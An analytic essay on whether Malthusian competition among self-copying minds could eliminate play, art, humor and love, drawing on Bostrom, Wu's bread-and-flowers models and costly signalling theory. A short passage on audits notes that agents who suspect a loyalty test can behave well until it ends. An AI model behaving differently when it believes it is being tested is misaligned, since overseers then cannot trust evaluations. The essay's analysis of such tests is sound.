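# Could competition eliminate play, humor, art and love?

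## The argument that competition could remove play, humor, art and love

Play, humor, art and love are among the things people value most, and all of them take time, energy and money. Several writers on humanity's long-term future argue that in a sufficiently competitive world, agents who gave up these pursuits would have more left for gaining resources and multiplying, and could in time displace the agents who kept them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which circulated as a draft from May 2001.

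A eudaimonic activity (from the Greek word for a flourishing life; Bostrom spells it "eudaemonic") is something people do largely for its own sake and value as part of a good life. An agent is anything that acts on goals, whether a person or a computer program. A eudaimonic agent spends some of its time or resources on eudaimonic activities, while a fitness-maximizer spends all its time and resources on surviving, gaining more resources and multiplying.

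### Fitness, selection and hidden functions

In biology, fitness is the rate at which a type leaves descendants, not a measure of health or merit. Competitive selection occurs when types differ in fitness. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) says it requires only that some individuals reproduce faster than others and pass the traits responsible to their offspring. The faster types then make up more of each new generation. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the things that multiply need not be alive.

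Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, produced selection in a test tube. They mixed RNA, the genetic material of a virus that infects bacteria, with its building blocks and the enzyme that copies it. After 20 minutes they moved a small drop into a fresh tube, let the copying resume, and repeated this about 75 times. Over the course of the experiment they cut the interval to 5 minutes, so that only molecules that finished copying early were carried forward. In nature the RNA also has to carry instructions for the virus's protein coat and for part of the copying enzyme. In the tube it needed neither set of instructions, because the researchers supplied the enzyme and a coat was no use there.

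After the fourth transfer, the tubes stopped yielding RNA that could make a virus. By the 74th transfer, the molecule had lost 83 percent of its length. The short version built new RNA 2.6 times as fast as the original and, because it was only 17 percent as long, produced complete copies about 15 times as fast (2.6 divided by 0.17).

The evidence from animals is less clear. The Mexican cavefish is a blind relative of a sighted river fish. In *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, Moran and colleagues (2015) calculated that vision uses 15 percent of the resting metabolism of a sighted fish weighing one gram, and 5 percent at 8.5 grams. A fish that stopped growing eyes in the dark would therefore need noticeably less food. But *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, a 2023 review, reports that few researchers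 have checked whether food is actually short in these caves, and that one experienced observer doubted it. Even when a trait that uses a lot of energy stops being useful and disappears, it can be hard to prove that the energy use was the reason.

An activity can benefit competitors even when they do it for some other reason. Most people who want sex are not thinking about descendants, for example, but their desire still produces them. Such a benefit is a hidden function. Some traits have no hidden function. The redness of blood, for example, is a by-product of the color of the molecule that carries oxygen. If play or art has a hidden function, competitors who gave it up would lose that benefit, and most of the dispute is over how much they would lose and whether they could get it elsewhere.

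### Bostrom's all-work-and-no-fun scenario

Bostrom's "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario starts from the premise that humor, love, games, art, dancing and friendship have a place in human life because the preferences and abilities behind them raised our ancestors' fitness. He had already sketched the argument in eleven steps in an appendix to *Existential Risks* (2002), where he uses this premise to answer the objection that play would not have evolved if it were a handicap. He replies that play was presumably adaptive in the past.

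The argument depends mostly on the premise that nothing guarantees play, humor, art and love will remain adaptive. Whether a trait is adaptive depends as much on the surroundings as on the trait, and the surroundings are about to change a good deal. Bostrom imagines that the fittest way of life might be "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", repetitive work aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic measure. He asks what grounds anyone has for being confident that drudgery would not win, though he offers no positive reason to think it would.

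The matter would hardly be urgent for biological humans, because a couple can have only about one child a year, the child takes about 15 years to mature, and selection needs many generations. The scenario therefore relies on a hypothetical technology, the emulation, which is a working computer copy of a particular human brain, made by scanning the brain in slices and rebuilding its connections in software. A copy of an adult mind would need no time to mature. Bostrom says a population of emulations could double in days or less, and the same would be true of other kinds of machine intelligence. If there were enough computers to run them, one emulation that doubled every week would become about 4.5 quadrillion after a year.

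Incomes would fall. Each new copy needs hardware and energy, and copying would continue until the average copy earned barely enough to keep itself running. This is a Malthusian condition, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that population growth drives wages back toward subsistence. Settling space would bring only brief relief. Bostrom notes that even a civilization expanding in every direction at the speed of light would gain resources at a rate that grows with the square of time, while unchecked copying grows exponentially.

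Under these conditions, agents that forgo leisure would spread. An emulation that spends a tenth of its income on music has that much less to spend on copies, and near subsistence it has no spare income to make up the difference. Bostrom thinks it safe to assume that at least some people alive now would upload, copy themselves many times and happily give up leisure if it increased their fitness, so the process could start without a new type of mind. Groups that foresaw their own decline might also cut back on eudaimonic activities before any rival overtook them.

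The workers in this scenario still have experiences. In another scenario in the same paper, competing minds outsource so much of their thinking that consciousness disappears.

### Why the present is a poor guide

One objection is that competition does not seem to be removing these things now. People in rich countries live far above subsistence, have fewer children than they could afford, and still throw parties. Bostrom replies that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our inherited wants do not fit present conditions and selection has not had time to catch up. He gives the example of a man who wants as many offspring as possible, who would probably do best to donate all the sperm he could, as a woman would to donate eggs. Hardly anyone does this, because people inherited a desire for sex and for raising children, but no great desire for descendants in the abstract.

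Bostrom expects that the gap would close if technology and society somehow stood still. Later generations might come to want descendants directly, or feel an instinctive dislike of birth control. Cultural change might close the gap faster than genetic change. He points to the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes all birth control and sees large families as a divine blessing. Hutterite women have had nine children on average.

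The disequilibrium also explains why Malthus looks so wrong. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population, and Bostrom (2009) put recent world growth at about 3 percent a year for the economy and just over 1 percent for population. If minds could copy themselves freely, the population would outgrow the economy. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives another reason to distrust recent experience. Technology has been changing so quickly that the practices best suited to one level of it have not had time to drive out their rivals before the next level arrived, but they will have time if technical progress ever slows.

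As Bostrom points out, the disequilibrium does not explain play and art. Unlike reliable contraception, dancing and joking are not new. People already did many of these apparently useless things in the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended some 12,000 years ago, and had done them for long enough that selection could have removed them if they were pure waste. So the activities either had a hidden benefit or came along with something else that was beneficial. Bostrom suggests that they served as hard-to-fake displays of health, status or wealth, although he doubts that future agents would need such displays.

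This long history is partly reassuring. It suggests that play and art were never the pure waste they appear to be, even for people whose survival was much less secure than ours. But their future depends on whatever benefit they brought. If that benefit disappears, or something else provides it using fewer resources, competition could eliminate them despite a hundred thousand years of success.

### Extinction and a shrinking share

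Fitness-maximizers could outcompete eudaimonic agents in two senses. In the usual biological sense, eudaimonic agents gradually lose their resources until they have none and die out. In a milder sense that Bostrom points to, they survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but make up an ever smaller share of the population and own an ever smaller share of its wealth.

Eudaimonic agents can grow in number while their share of the population shrinks. Suppose they start out equal in number to the fitness-maximizers and grow by 1 percent a year, while the fitness-maximizers grow by 2 percent. After a century, there are 2.7 times as many eudaimonic agents as at the start, but they make up 27 percent of the total. After five centuries, there are about 145 times as many as at the start, but they make up less than 1 percent of the total.

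If property rights are enforced almost perfectly, eudaimonic agents keep what they have and only their share of the total declines. Otherwise, more efficient neighbors may eventually take their property, and Bostrom doubts that eudaimonic agents could hold them off forever.

Bostrom calls the shrinking share a disaster, even though the people in the example are thriving. He compares the fitness-maximizers to a ravaging fire that consumes space, sunlight and matter which eudaimonic agents would otherwise have put to better use, and he mourns the lost opportunity. He had been less firm two years earlier in *Existential Risks*, where he wrote that a shrinking share "may or may not" amount to an existential catastrophe, depending on how much potential went to waste.

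The harsher verdict assumes that good lives which never come to exist count as a loss, and not everyone shares that view. Someone who cares mainly about how well existing agents live has much less reason to worry. The verdict also depends on the eudaimonic agents being able to claim those resources if nobody else did, as Bostrom concedes later in the 2004 paper. He allows that fitness-maximizers could do good on balance if they made the total large enough, even while reducing the eudaimonic agents' fraction of it.

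### How strong the claim is

Bostrom says near the start of the paper that he is not predicting any of this. He is arguing against what he calls the Panglossian view, after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. On this view, evolution has led from microbes to minds, and culture from there to science and long lives, so we can trust further evolution to lead somewhere good.

He has two objections to it. First, the progress so far may have been luck. If life died out early on 999 of every thousand planets, the only observers would be on the remaining one. They would see an unbroken record of progress behind them, but could not infer the odds from it. Second, even if past progress was more or less bound to happen, later development could still go wrong, as the all-work-and-no-fun scenario illustrates.

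Bostrom is just as cautious in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He supposes that the owners of emulations would set their workers' moods to whatever earned the highest return. That mood might be a sullen, anxious concentration on avoiding mistakes, though he claims only that "we do not know that it is not so". He adds that if joyful eagerness makes for the best workers, an economy of emulations could be close to paradise.

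Others have gone further. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) was "pretty sure" that brutal competition between minds able to edit themselves necessarily removes everything that is not directly and maximally productive, including love, family, art and hobbies. Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, thought it seemed inevitable that minds very unlike ours would come to dominate, and likened them to the stripped-down RNA of the 1967 experiment. Schwitzgebel also expects competition to return, even in a world of almost limitless technology, because a single lineage that multiplies exponentially is enough to restart it. But he thinks the result need not be grim, since sexual selection might favor great artistic taste and selection between groups might favor loyalty and companionship.

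Alexander's version has to assume, as Bostrom's does not, that love and art bring no indirect benefit that justifies the resources they use, or that competitors could get the same benefits with fewer resources. Showing that love and art aren't *directly* productive is not enough, since schooling isn't either. The comparison with RNA has the same gap. Those molecules could lose most of their genome because Mills and colleagues supplied the enzyme and the molecules didn't need a coat. It is an open question whether anything would supply future competitors with the benefits of play or friendship as easily. Bostrom's weaker claim survives this objection, but he doesn't say how probable the outcome is.

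### Four questions for each activity

To get any closer to odds, one has to take the activities separately, since there is no reason why humor and parental love should share a fate. Four questions matter for each:

1. What function did the activity serve?
2. Will future competitors need that function?
3. Is the activity the cheapest way to serve it?
4. Is what survives still what people value?

Bostrom compares minds that insist on doing their own thinking to hobbyists who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans. The original function of a vegetable patch was to provide food. An emulation would not need food, so it might have no reason to keep one. Living people do need food, but a commercial farm grows the same vegetables with a fraction of the labor, so growing their own is a more expensive way to feed themselves.

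Gardening persists anyway. Perhaps this is only because gardeners live far enough above subsistence, in which case gardening would not survive a return to Malthusian conditions. Or perhaps gardens also provide exercise and something to talk about with the neighbors, and food was only ever part of their function. A replacement can also serve a function without preserving what people value. An automated greenhouse that fed the whole street would fully replace gardens as a source of food but keep almost nothing of what gardeners enjoy.

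Studies of animals and people can show what an activity does for those who engage in it, but not whether a mind that can be copied would have the same need. Experiments with artificial agents come closer to answering that, as do forecasts of an economy of emulations, though the forecasts are more speculative. Signalling theory mainly helps us judge whether something that uses fewer resources could serve the same purpose. Whether what remains would be worth having is a matter of values, though it helps to know in some detail what would remain. Formal models can help determine how strong competition must be before it eliminates an activity that uses up resources.

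## Models of when competition removes a costly activity

### A calculation with two types

Suppose two types of agent can copy themselves and start out equal in number. Pure workers put all their effort into work and double in number every period. Eudaimonic agents spend 5 percent of their effort on play, which adds nothing to their growth, so they complete 95 doublings in the time the pure workers complete 100.

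| Periods | Growth of pure workers | Growth of eudaimonic agents | Eudaimonic agents per pure worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 million-fold | 524,000-fold | 1/2 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4.0 × 10^28 | 1/32 |
| 200 | 1.6 × 10^60 | 1.6 × 10^57 | 1/1,024 |

The odds halve every 20 periods. If play took only 1 percent of their effort, the odds would halve every 100 periods, so devoting less effort to play delays the decline without preventing it. For emulations that doubled every week, 200 periods would last less than four years.

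Both types keep growing while resources are unlimited. But after 200 doublings a single agent would have more copies than there are atoms in the Earth, so growth has to stop long before then. Suppose there is room for only a million agents, and a new copy can start only when an old one shuts down. A type whose share falls then also falls in number. If the pure workers keep their advantage in copying, the eudaimonic agents will fall from half a million to about a thousand by the time pure workers outnumber them 1,024 to 1.

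If play has a hidden function that makes the other 95 percent of an agent's effort 5.3 percent more productive, the gain offsets the effort spent on play (0.95 × 1.053 is almost exactly 1) and the decline stops. A 3 percent gain would only slow the decline, with the odds halving about every 47 periods. With a 6 percent gain, the eudaimonic agents would slowly take over.

Competition can still remove an activity that makes up for the effort it takes if a substitute gives the same benefit for less effort. A third type that got the same 5.3 percent benefit from a routine taking 1 percent of its effort would grow about 4 percent faster than both of the others, and the ratio of players to this type would halve roughly every 24 periods.

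### Bread and flowers

The two-type calculation is about individuals who differ in how they spend their effort. It leaves open what happens when a whole society likes something that does nothing for its numbers. The economist Lemin Wu built a model of this case to explain why people stayed poor for most of history. Wu (2015), in *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?*, divides goods by how much they add to welfare compared with how much they add to population growth. The luxuriousness of a good is the ratio

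(∂U/∂E) / (∂n/∂E)

where U is a person's welfare, n is the growth rate of the population and E is the amount of the good each person consumes. The top of the fraction is the extra welfare from a little more of the good, and the bottom is the extra population growth from the same amount. Luxuries have a high ratio and subsistence goods a low one. The division is relative: beef is a luxury compared with potatoes and a subsistence good compared with diamonds.

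Wu reduces the economy to bread, which feeds people, and flowers, which they enjoy. Because land is limited, population growth always brings bread per person back to the level at which births equal deaths. Nothing comparable pulls flowers down. In an isolated economy, welfare therefore settles at

U = x̄ × (B/A)^β × (β/(1−β))^β

where x̄ is the amount of bread per person that keeps the population constant, A and B are the productivity of bread-making and flower-growing, and β is the weight people give to flowers. Only the ratio of B to A matters, so general progress that raises both equally has no lasting effect on welfare.

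Suppose people weigh the two goods equally and output rises with the square root of the number of workers. If flower-growing becomes four times as productive, each person ends up with as much bread as before and four times as many flowers, and welfare doubles permanently. If bread-making becomes four times as productive, the population grows sixteenfold. Each person ends up with as much bread as before but a quarter as many flowers, and welfare halves.

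A stronger taste for flowers also raises welfare in the long run. People give up some bread, the population shrinks, and each person in the smaller population ends up with as much bread as before and more flowers. Wu calls luxury "socially free" for this reason, though he adds that the burden falls on people who die early or are never born.

This qualifies the all-work-and-no-fun scenario, because a population can be at subsistence in bread, with no prospect of ever having more, and still have plenty of music. But everyone in a village has the same tastes, so the model leaves out the competition in the two-type calculation. A villager who preferred bread could presumably raise more children, and if the children shared that preference, the flower-lovers would dwindle. Wu answers that flowers attract mates, so someone who refused to buy them would eat better but have more trouble finding a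 mate. Luxuries that don't burden the group would then last only as long as they also benefit the individuals who buy them. Agents that copy themselves don't need mates, so they would have to get some other private benefit from flowers.

### Why migration favors bread

If flower technology grows faster than bread technology, welfare in the isolated economy rises forever, at β times the difference between the two growth rates. Wu thinks flower technology should have grown faster. Craftsmen could keep their methods secret and profit from them, while a farmer with a better crop could not stop the neighbors from planting it. Manufacturing also allows more division of labor and is less limited by natural conditions. But he accepts the usual view that living standards hardly rose before the Industrial Revolution, even though bread technology improved about thirtyfold. The two kinds of technology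 must therefore have grown at about the same rate for ten thousand years, and Malthus's mechanism does not explain why.

Wu's explanation is competition between groups. If one of many identical villages discovers a better way to grow flowers, people from the others move there until crowding makes life no better than elsewhere. By then its residents have more flowers but too little bread to raise enough children to replace themselves, so the village stays full only because newcomers keep arriving. They bring methods and tastes from their old villages, which dilute the ones that made the village attractive.

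By contrast, when a village gets better at making bread, its population grows and its people have fewer flowers than their neighbors. Some of them leave and take the better bread-making with them. Migration therefore spreads bread technology, while flower technology remains where it began and gets diluted. Similarly, if the young women of one village start to expect more flowers from their suitors, immigrants who care less about flowers gradually weaken the custom.

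Conquest can have the same effect, and so can the fear of it. Wu's most pointed example is the ancient Chinese kingdom of Qin, where the reformer Shang Yang punished commerce, rewarded farming and restricted entertainment. Qin later defeated its six rivals and united China. We can't infer from one victory whether the limits on entertainment helped, since they came with other reforms, but the policy does show that a state could see entertainment as a drain on its strength. Farming's displacement of hunting and gathering is a larger case of the same kind.

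### How much competition is enough

Wu derives a threshold for two villages whose flower technology drifts up and down at random around a rising trend. Living standards rise in the long run only if

g > (k/2) × (βδ)^(1/3) × (σ²)^(2/3)

Here g is how much faster flower technology tends to grow than bread technology, δ is how strongly population growth responds to bread per person, σ is the size of the random swings, and k is a constant of about 0.78. With β = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.02, the threshold for g is 0.78 per thousand a year, which matches k only by coincidence. Wu puts the historical growth of bread technology at about 0.5 per thousand a year. Flower technology could therefore have grown at up to 1.28 per thousand a year, about two and a half times as fast as bread technology, without any lasting rise in living standards.

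Wu's value of δ is probably too high. In *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson used English wages and population from 1250 to 1870 to estimate how population responds to income. They found that doubling real income added only 3 to 6 percentage points to population growth per decade. That corresponds to a δ between about a tenth and a thirtieth of Wu's, although the comparison is rough because they measured the response to income as a whole, not to bread alone. With their estimates in Wu's formula, the threshold falls to between 0.24 and 0.35 per thousand.

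This drop is small for such a large change in δ because the formula takes a cube root. When selection is weak, the villages have time to diverge further. The larger gap gives people more reason to move, and the migrants' habits differ more from those of their hosts. Each move therefore has a larger effect, which makes up for much of the weakness in selection.

The formula covers only two villages and assumes that people move instantly and at no cost. It also assumes that immigrants' methods replace local ones even when the local ones are better. That can happen after an invasion. Europeans, for example, lost the Roman recipe for a durable mortar when the empire fell and relearned it only in the thirteenth century. But this assumption is implausible for peaceful migration.

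Wu therefore ran simulations on a ten-by-ten grid of regions. Bread technology improved by 0.5 percent a decade and flower technology by 1 percent, with random swings of 5 percent. He set δ at 0.2 per decade, a fifth of the value in his formula. If a neighboring region was twice as rich, about 1 percent of people moved there in a typical year. Average welfare rose about tenfold over ten thousand years without migration, and just as much when people migrated but brought no technology with them. When migrants did bring their technology, the upward trend disappeared, and the richest region was never more than twice as well off as the poorest.

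He then let people keep whichever method was better, so that no technology was lost. Welfare rose slowly and leveled off after about 20,000 years, at a higher level than before. Nobody in this version forgets how to grow flowers, but improved bread-making still spreads more easily, which is enough to stop welfare from growing. This result bears on the hope that good things will survive because people recognize them as good. Reducing migration to a tenth of its original rate did not restore the growth either.

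The random swings mattered more. With swings of 5 percent a decade, selection could cancel a growth advantage of up to 1 percentage point for flowers, but with swings of 3 percent it could cancel only 0.6, because selection is weaker when regions differ less.

### Evidence for the pattern

Some of the model's assumptions can be checked. In earlier work on England before 1800, Wu compared birth and death rates with the prices of particular goods. The affordability of barley and oats, which the poor ate, accounted for almost all of the effect of wages on births and deaths. These grains made up about a tenth of the economy. The rest, including wheat, beef, cotton and candles, had hardly any effect on population. If this is right, even a poor country spent most of its income on luxuries in Wu's sense.

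Imported crops show the same contrast. Wu cites estimates that by the end of the eighteenth century, tea, coffee and sugar had improved English welfare as much as a 16 percent rise in income would have. The potato accounted for about a quarter of the Old World's population growth between 1700 and 1900.

The best evidence for migration comes from towns. Between 1600 and 1650, the urban population of northern Europe grew by 0.32 percent a year, even though deaths in the towns exceeded births by 0.33 percent of the population a year. Migrants from the countryside must therefore have added 0.65 percent to the urban population each year. In the 1881 census of England and Wales, most farming counties had lost people to other places, while most industrial counties had gained them.

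These figures support the first half of Wu's mechanism, in which people leave places rich in bread for places rich in flowers and fail to replace themselves there. They do not show the second half, because a farm laborer who moved to Amsterdam may have learned a trade without weakening the city's crafts, and people in the countryside can also learn from towns. Wu has hardly any data on migration over longer distances, where conquest would matter more.

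### Did living standards stagnate at all?

Wu also co-wrote *Entertaining Malthus* (Dutta, Levine and colleagues, 2018), which draws a different conclusion from nearly the same model. It assumes that people need food to survive but enjoy other things too. An earlier abstract, reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read* (2014), calls the two goods bread and circuses. Circuses are entertainment and have no effect on survival. Population growth holds down food per person, but technology can keep improving everything else.

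The two papers agree up to this point, but Wu looks for a force that kept luxuries down, while Dutta and colleagues doubt that anything did. They point to revised historical data in which living standards varied much more across time and place than economists used to think. In an earlier abstract, they argue that the belief in flat living standards rests mainly on records of food production, which is where a Malthusian economy would show no progress. By some of the newer estimates, income per person doubled in England between 1270 and 1700 and almost tripled in the Netherlands between 1000 and 1500.

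Wu thinks the truth lies between the two papers, and he reconciles them by dividing luxuries again, into universal and provincial ones. Everyone wants universal luxuries, such as comfortable houses, so places that have them attract migrants, and competition keeps these luxuries scarce. Provincial luxuries appeal only to people of one culture, so outsiders do not move to get them and these luxuries can keep growing. He suggests this is why preindustrial cultures varied so much while material life was so uniformly poor.

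In *Tuesday Economic Growth Blogging*, the economic historian Brad DeLong uses physical evidence to draw a similar division. He considers it certain that most people before 1900 lived close to subsistence in what affects reproduction. The world's population grew by about 0.08 percent a year between 3000 BC and AD 1500, whereas a well-fed preindustrial population would have grown by about 1.4 percent, and skeletons show that poor diets made people about four inches shorter. He declines to quantify luxuries or culture. Nobody has a good measure of how much music or storytelling people enjoyed in 1000 BC, so the claim that they stagnated is much weaker than the claim that food did.

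Other historians reject more of the Malthusian picture. Their usual target is Gregory Clark, who wrote in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person in 100,000 BC. *In defense of the Malthusian interpretation of history* (Clark 2008) replied to four critical reviews of the book. One of the reviewers, Persson, objected in *The Malthus delusion* (2008) that no known society has had as many children as biology allows. People married later when times were hard, and a family with a little extra income could spend it on something other than another child. Persson also cited estimates that put average income in the Roman Empire at more than twice subsistence, and in England in 1688 at about three and a half times. *Clark's Malthus delusion* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues 2017) traced part of the disagreement to Clark's assumption that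 people worked the same number of days each year throughout the period.

A few centuries of high incomes do not refute the Malthusian model. DeLong (2026) simulated a Malthusian economy with random plagues and good harvests, and in one run living standards rose for 500 years before collapsing. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that after a plague, England's population would have needed between 116 and 354 years to recover half of its losses, so wages could stay high for many generations.

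The historian Bret Devereaux argues in ACOUP's *On the Use and Abuse of Malthus* (2025) that farming societies have not existed long enough, or continuously enough, to reach the Malthusian long run. He adds that two societies with the same amount of food can have very different living standards. A family that eats 3,000 calories a day under a tiled roof, with good pottery and water from an aqueduct, is better off than one that eats the same in a hut and fetches water from a well.

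The objection from slowness is much weaker for minds that can be copied. In the model that Bouscasse and colleagues use, steady technical progress keeps wages permanently above the level they would have without it, and the gap is larger when population responds more slowly. With their main estimates for England, progress of 2 percent a decade would keep wages about 3.4 times as high as they would be with no progress. If population responded a hundred times as strongly, wages would be only about 1 percent higher. Copyable workers could respond more strongly than that, so they would need extraordinarily fast progress to stay well above subsistence. Persson's point about choice is also only partly reassuring, because agents who choose to make few copies will be outnumbered by those who choose to make many.

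Ownership may be a better reason to doubt that everything would go into population growth. In *The Third Check*, Allen (2025) argues that if everyone had shared the land in the ancient Middle East, better farming would only have produced more poor farmers. Private landlords wanted rent, so they kept the number of farmers on their estates below what the land could feed. They spent the surplus on craftsmen, soldiers and priests, which supported the first cities. Allen's laborers stay at subsistence in both town and country, so what the surplus buys depends on the owners' tastes.

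### What would have to hold for future agents

Wu admits that his theory is close to a tautology. He defines a luxury as something that adds to individual welfare while reducing the group's fitness, so competition between groups is bound to work against it. The model predicts what happens to luxuries such as flowers, but we need evidence to determine whether play or friendship is more like a luxury or more like a necessity such as bread.

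Whether competition removes an activity can also change over time. Wu's example is literacy, which he says began as a luxury for people who wanted to read the Bible and later gave whole countries better engineers and scientists. His formula implies that such a switch has dramatic effects even when the underlying change is tiny, because even weak selection between groups is quite powerful. In the two-type calculation, however, a small net disadvantage causes only a very slow decline.

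Either result applies to future agents only if they differ from one another. If every agent plays, there are no pure workers to take over. In Wu's formula, the threshold grows faster than the swings that make groups diverge, so doubling σ raises the threshold two and a half times. If all groups followed the same policies, this kind of competition would be a much smaller threat, unless one group adopted different ones.

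The differences also have to be inherited. Suppose that in every period of the two-type calculation, 1 percent of the pure workers took up play, and no players gave it up. The eudaimonic share would then settle at about 29 percent instead of shrinking toward zero. Human children often develop other interests even when their parents want them to care only about work, and that may have protected many pastimes. Software copies would be far more faithful, at least until experience changed them.

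Eudaimonic agents disappear when a resource that both types of agent need, such as hardware or energy, is scarce. Without that scarcity, they only become a smaller share of the population. A central authority could prevent this competition by rationing copying.

Finally, groups have to be in contact. An isolated village can enjoy its flowers indefinitely, but Wu's simulations suggest that very little migration is enough to end this. The kind of contact also matters, and Wu thinks trade and printing helped end the old pattern because they let people buy a distant region's goods or learn its methods without moving there. Digital agents could send each other techniques even more easily, so the bias in migration might hardly affect them. They could still buy or seize each other's hardware, and a group that spent heavily on flowers would have less to defend itself with. Provincial luxuries would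 be no safer than universal ones against such a rival, which would want the hardware whether or not it valued the luxuries.

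## Costly signalling: how a wasteful display can pay, and what could replace it

In Wu's model, villagers keep buying flowers because flowers help them attract mates. The best-known explanation for why anyone would prefer a mate who spends so much on something useless is the handicap principle, which the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975. A peacock's train seems to make the bird slower and easier for predators to spot. Zahavi thought females prefer long trains because of this burden, since a weaker male would not have survived with one.

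A display of this kind is a costly signal, reliable because it takes more resources than anyone who lacks the quality displayed can spare. In their critical history *The Handicap Principle*, Penn and Számadó (2019) find almost the same argument in the earlier work of the economist Thorstein Veblen, who thought rich people bought useless luxuries to prove that they could afford the waste.

Richard Dawkins objected that, by the logic of Zahavi's first version, selection should favor males with only one leg and one eye. A choosy female also passes the handicap on to her offspring, and in the first mathematical model of the idea, this soon cancelled her gain from a better mate. In 1977 Zahavi added the assumption, which later models relied on, that the same display is a greater burden on a weak male than on a strong one.

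Alan Grafen built a formal model on this assumption in 1990. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, give his example, in which a male's fitness is

w = p^r × q^a

Here q is the male's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, a is how much he advertises, p is how much a female gives him in response, and r is a constant. The first factor is his reproductive success and the second is his chance of survival.

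Suppose raising a male's advertising level, a, from 1 to 2 increases his reproductive success by half. If his quality is 0.9, his chance of survival falls from 90 to 81 percent, and his fitness rises by 35 percent. If his quality is 0.5, his chance of survival falls from 50 to 25 percent, and his fitness falls by 25 percent. Females can trust the extra advertising because only the better male gains from it.

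### A display and an audit

The same logic applies to agents who want work or allies instead of mates. Suppose that being recognized as capable is worth 10 units of income, and that a display costs a capable agent 4 units and an incapable one 12. A capable agent gains 6 by displaying, while an incapable one would lose 2 and so doesn't display. Observers can therefore treat the display as proof of ability, even if it has no other use.

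*Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) explains that the costs don't have to differ if the benefits do. If the display cost everyone 4, but recognition was worth only 3 to incapable agents because they would soon lose the job, they still wouldn't display.

Suppose a trusted firm offers an audit that inspects an agent's qualities directly, costs 1 and never makes a mistake. A capable agent gains 9 from the audit instead of 6 from the display. An incapable agent would pay the fee and fail. Once observers accept the firm's certificates, anyone who keeps displaying spends 3 extra units for no added benefit.

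Competition would then remove the display. Suppose agents earn 100 from their ordinary work and spend everything on copying themselves. Audited agents then have 109 to spend, and displayers have 106. If the number of audited agents doubles every period, the ratio of displayers to audited agents halves about every 36 periods.

Without an audit, the display could last a long time. *Conflicts, Assortative Matching, and the Evolution of Signaling Norms* (2021) analyzes a similar model in which capable agents send a costly signal to pair up with each other. They keep sending it even when incapable agents are vanishingly rare. Selection could therefore eliminate almost all the incapable agents without ending the display.

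### Bostrom's three doubts

Bostrom finds it hard to rule out that play and art will survive because of their value as displays, but he gives three reasons for doubt. Many displays in nature serve sexual selection, and future reproduction may be asexual, as it would be for emulations. Audits may convey the same information using fewer resources. Finally, the displays that survive may not be worth having, and he asks whether they would resemble the nightingale's song or the toad's "monosyllabic croak".

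### Displays without mating

Many displays are aimed at mates, but animals and people also display to others. Bostrom's list of what a display can reveal includes the quality of one's allies and the willingness to win a fight. Agents that copy themselves would still need allies and might still fight.

*The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) simulates agents that signal to potential partners in cooperation. In the simulations, costly signals evolved when the cooperation they brought was worth more than they cost. A signal's net benefit was a better predictor of how common it became than its cost was.

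*Why Honor Heroes?* (2024) models agents who display to win followers. If each agent follows two others and nobody can have more than 20 followers, only the most competent tenth of the population display. The displays escalate until the least competent displayers only break even. Smaller audiences support more displayers. If just ten agents see each display, the share of displayers rises to a fifth.

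These models weaken Bostrom's point about asexual reproduction, but competition for followers preserves display only among an elite. Most people who sing or tell jokes are not in the top tenth, so this contest would give them no reason to continue. Straffon (2021) argues in *The Peacock Fallacy* that art signals prestige rather than good genes. If so, art could outlast sexual reproduction wherever prestige still mattered.

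Copying may threaten display more than the lack of sex does. Someone who has worked with one copy of an emulation already knows roughly what the next copy can do, so the new copy has less need to display its abilities than a stranger would.

### What an audit can measure

Bostrom points out that professional lenders rely more on bank statements and ownership certificates than on designer suits and Rolex watches. A lender mainly wants to know whether the client can repay, and documents are good evidence of that, but other qualities are harder to inspect.

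An auditor can test creativity only by asking for something new and judging the result, so the audit would include some creative work, though far less than a career in poetry does. If the applicant were an emulation, the auditor could give each of a hundred copies a different problem and have the results the same afternoon.

Loyalty is harder to verify because it matters most when an agent would gain from betrayal, and an agent who suspects a test can behave well until it is over. Auditors could test copies of an applicant with staged temptations, but applicants who knew about the practice would have reason to treat every temptation as staged. Bostrom imagines that mind-scanning and control over motivation might let agents prove a permanent commitment to an alliance. If that worked, love would lose some of its value as a guarantee of loyalty.

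Judgment in new situations would be hard to audit, because nobody can write a test for a situation that nobody has foreseen. Displays don't solve this problem either. A good poem suggests that the poet's mind works well in general, which may give some idea of how the poet would cope with the unexpected, but a long and varied record of past work suggests the same thing, probably more reliably.

An audit can replace a display without being perfect. With the numbers above, a capable agent does better with the audit than with the display as long as the audit passes more than 70 percent of capable agents. Passing incapable agents is a more serious mistake than failing capable ones. If the audit passes more than 10 percent of incapable agents, all of them have reason to try it. If they also outnumbered capable agents ten to one, they would then receive most of the certificates.

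Agents would also try to game the test. An incapable agent gains by cheating if learning to pass costs it less than 9, on top of the fee of 1. Auditors could keep changing the test, but that would make it more expensive.

Displays have the same weakness. *Undermining Mental Proof* argues that AI can make cooperation harder by making thinking easier. For instance, a thoughtful letter is weaker evidence of care if a program could have written it. If a machine cut an incapable agent's cost of displaying from 12 to 9, incapable agents would display too, and the display would no longer show who is capable.

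The auditor also has to be honest. An incapable agent would pay up to 10 for a false certificate, ten times the ordinary fee. If one in ten such frauds were discovered, an auditor would need to have more than 90 units of future business at stake for honesty to pay better.

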